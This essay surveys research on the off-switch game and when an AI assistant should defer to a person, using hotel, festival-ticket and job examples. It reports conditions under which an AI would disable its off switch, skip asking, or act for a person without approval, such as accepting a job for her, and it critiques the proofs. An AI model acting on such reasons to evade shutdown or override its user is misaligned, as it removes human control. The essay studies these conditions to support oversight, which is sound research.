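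In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can take an action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. The researchers prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot believes the action could be either good or bad for the person. The person stops the robot only when the action would do harm, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

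Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob may book a hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, but asking first is worth 18, because she will approve 60% of the time and gain 30 on average when she does. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking first is worth 40.5, compared with 40 for booking without asking.

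A few misheard answers can erase a margin that small. If Rob sometimes mishears yes as no and no as yes, asking stops being worthwhile in the second case once he mishears about one answer in 80. In the first case, asking stays worthwhile until he mishears more than 31% of her answers.

For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

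gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the person's approval responds to the value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

If the person approved or refused at random, the first term would be zero and waiting could only lose value. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear that the car should drive there safely, and the toddler can't tell when something is wrong, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

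Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't work out which action to propose. The more actions it could choose from, the more value is lost. The researchers also assume that the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it could learn in other ways, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

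Neth objects that a robot may not value learning at all. The festival ticket example shows how this can happen under the worst-case rule. If Ana errs 1% of the time, deferring is worth 5.9 points on average, but the worst possible result is that she accepts a ticket she will hate. An assistant that cares only about the worst result would do nothing, because the result then can't be worse than 0. Neth adds that real systems can only approximate the correct way to update their beliefs. A system that expects to misread evidence can sometimes do better by refusing it, even when getting it takes no time or effort.

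### When each side knows something different

Ana knows her own tastes, but the assistant may know more about the festival. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system that knows something the person doesn't can have good reason not to defer, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files on a computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

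| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which averages 1 point. The pair can average 1.75 points if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since that can lose at most 1 point.

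Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make every decision without any loss if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can pass on all its information. But in some games, giving the person more information, or the system less, backfires because the system then does best by deferring less often. The proofs assume that asking has no downside and that there is only one decision.

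These results support leaving the decision about the festival to Ana. The assistant can tell her the dates, the line-up and the weather forecast in a few lines, but she couldn't tell it everything about her tastes as easily.

### Deferral with learned preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a robot that already has beliefs about the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* adds a learning step. The person sends the robot a set of preferences, and the robot infers a utility function from them and then compares a new action with the status quo. The results depend on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the person is.

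| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot has uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no mistakes | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if its average value is highest |

The bottom-left case is the dangerous one. Suppose a robot has only a single estimate, that the new action is worth 2 points more than the status quo. It expects an error-prone person to reject the action some of the time, so it calculates that asking is worth less than 2 points on average. It would reach the same conclusion even if its estimate were badly wrong. Many reward models output only a single score, so a system that relied on such a model would calculate no benefit from asking.

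The researchers checked this in 1,000 simulated runs, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy preferences generated from it. A learner that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three others kept a posterior, calculated with methods ranging from a rough approximation to a more exact one. These three sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little. The simulated people behaved as the learners assumed, so the runs test the calculations but not how well those assumptions describe real people.

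If each message carries a penalty, deferring is harder to justify. A robot with no uncertainty will then never defer, even to a person who makes no mistakes. An uncertain one will defer only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. With the festival ticket, the gain from asking a reliable Ana is 4 points if the assistant is 60% sure, but only 0.5 if it is 95% sure. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that people who want to stay in control shouldn't penalise messages. But interruptions take up Ana's time, and an assistant that ignored this would ask too often. The theorems describe what a system would do if it were free to choose, but a designer can restrict its choices. Instead of removing the penalty, Ana could require the assistant to get her approval for certain purchases, whatever it calculates.

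An assistant that defers to a person also decides what to propose. The researchers compare a robot that suggests the action with the greatest expected improvement with one that suggests whatever the person is most likely to accept. Suppose one change to Ana's plans has a 60% chance of being 10 points better for her, and another has a 95% chance of being 1 point better. If she can refuse either without loss, the first has an expected gain of 6 points and the second 0.95, but an assistant rewarded for acceptances would choose the second. The researchers call this the "corporate" strategy because it leads to many more exchanges, from which companies that charge by use profit.

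### Does deferral require incomplete preferences?

Forcing people to choose between incomparable options can make them look error-prone, and a robot with no uncertainty never defers to an error-prone person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon therefore want to let people leave options unranked, with a separate payoff for each utility function. They state that, with this change, if the person makes no mistakes, no alternative to deferring is better on every utility function.

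The result assumes that the person keeps the status quo whenever the new option isn't better. Suppose Ana already has the better-paid job near her parents, and her assistant could accept, on her behalf, the more meaningful job abroad. If it asks, she finds neither job better and stays where she is, but if it accepts without asking, she ends up abroad. Neither outcome is better, so the result permits the assistant either to ask or to resign on her behalf. If she instead has both offers and no job, the status quo is unemployment, which is worse than either job, so the assumption doesn't help her choose between them.

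Uncertainty can even make asking worse than acting. Suppose the assistant knows that a new job would raise one of Ana's scores, pay or meaning, by 10 and lower the other by 1, but considers it equally likely to be either one. If it asks her, she will work out which score would rise, find neither job better, and stay in her current one. Accepting the new job without asking would raise each score by 4.5 on average, so it is better than asking by the paper's own standard.

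This example contradicts the claim that nothing does better than deferring to a rational person. The proof of that claim reuses a step from the case with a single utility function, where a rational person always gets the higher of the two values. The step fails here because someone who keeps the status quo in every doubtful case doesn't get the higher value on every function.

A system also doesn't need to model incomplete preferences in order to defer. When the assistant was 60% sure about the festival ticket, each possibility it considered was an ordinary complete ranking, and it still gained by asking Ana even if she erred 20% of the time (4 points against 2). Asking helped because the assistant was uncertain which ranking was hers. A model of incomplete preferences lets the assistant recognise that Ana has no ranking of the jobs, but the reason not to resign for her has to come from elsewhere,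 such as a rule that only she may make that decision.

### Who should settle a hard choice

When Ana can't rank her options, someone still has to choose. Wang considers three approaches: the system can leave the choice to the person, pick at random, or try to settle how the options rank.

Wang calls a hard choice *resolved* when a person comes to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. Sartre's student might think about what he owes his mother and his country until he wants to join the Free French. He would have changed himself by forming that preference. Tossing a coin would have picked an option without giving him a preference. Wang's *Resolution Problem* is that AI agents can't yet reconsider their objectives as a person can, so they can only do the equivalent of tossing a coin, such as randomising or applying fixed weights.

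It isn't obvious that people should want AI agents to resolve hard choices themselves. An agent that could change its objectives might change them in ways that people don't want, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also think that some trade-offs between values should be theirs to make, however capable the system is. But Wang suggests that agents would have to resolve hard choices if they should ever be accountable for them, because picking at random breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. Wang calls this a big "if" and leaves the question open.

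The answer is easier for Ana's choice between two job offers. The preference has to be hers, because she will live with the result and only she can decide what kind of life she wants. While she decides, her assistant can describe both jobs, ask the employers for more time and remind her of the deadline.

In other cases, deferring to the person is impractical. A self-driving car may face many hard trade-offs on one trip, and handing each one to the passenger would be dangerous and pointless. Wang makes the same point about algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. People can still settle some of these choices in advance. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. Each rule ranks patients automatically when an organ arrives, but the researchers left the choice between the best rules to policymakers. Similarly, Ana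 could tell her car whether to favour a smooth ride or a quick one. Her setting would reflect how she felt when she chose it, so she should be able to change it when she is late.

For small choices, such as Lisbon or Barcelona, flipping a coin is quick and easy. It can also balance Ana's competing wishes more fairly than a fixed rule. Suppose she can't rank a cheap, slow train against a fast, expensive one, and her assistant books 100 such journeys for her. If it flipped a coin each time, she would take each kind of train about half the time. If it instead gave slightly more weight to price, it would book the slow train every time, and she would lose many hours because of a weighting she never chose. She might still prefer a fixed rule because it makes her days predictable, so the assistant can ask her once which she prefers.

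Sometimes an AI system has to act before anyone can tell it what the person wants. If Ana became too ill to write, her assistant couldn't ask her whether to answer her friends in her style, and choosing at random might embarrass her. It could send a short note in its own name, telling them that she is ill and will reply when she can. That would leave the choice to her once she recovered, whereas she couldn't take back messages that her friends had believed were hers.
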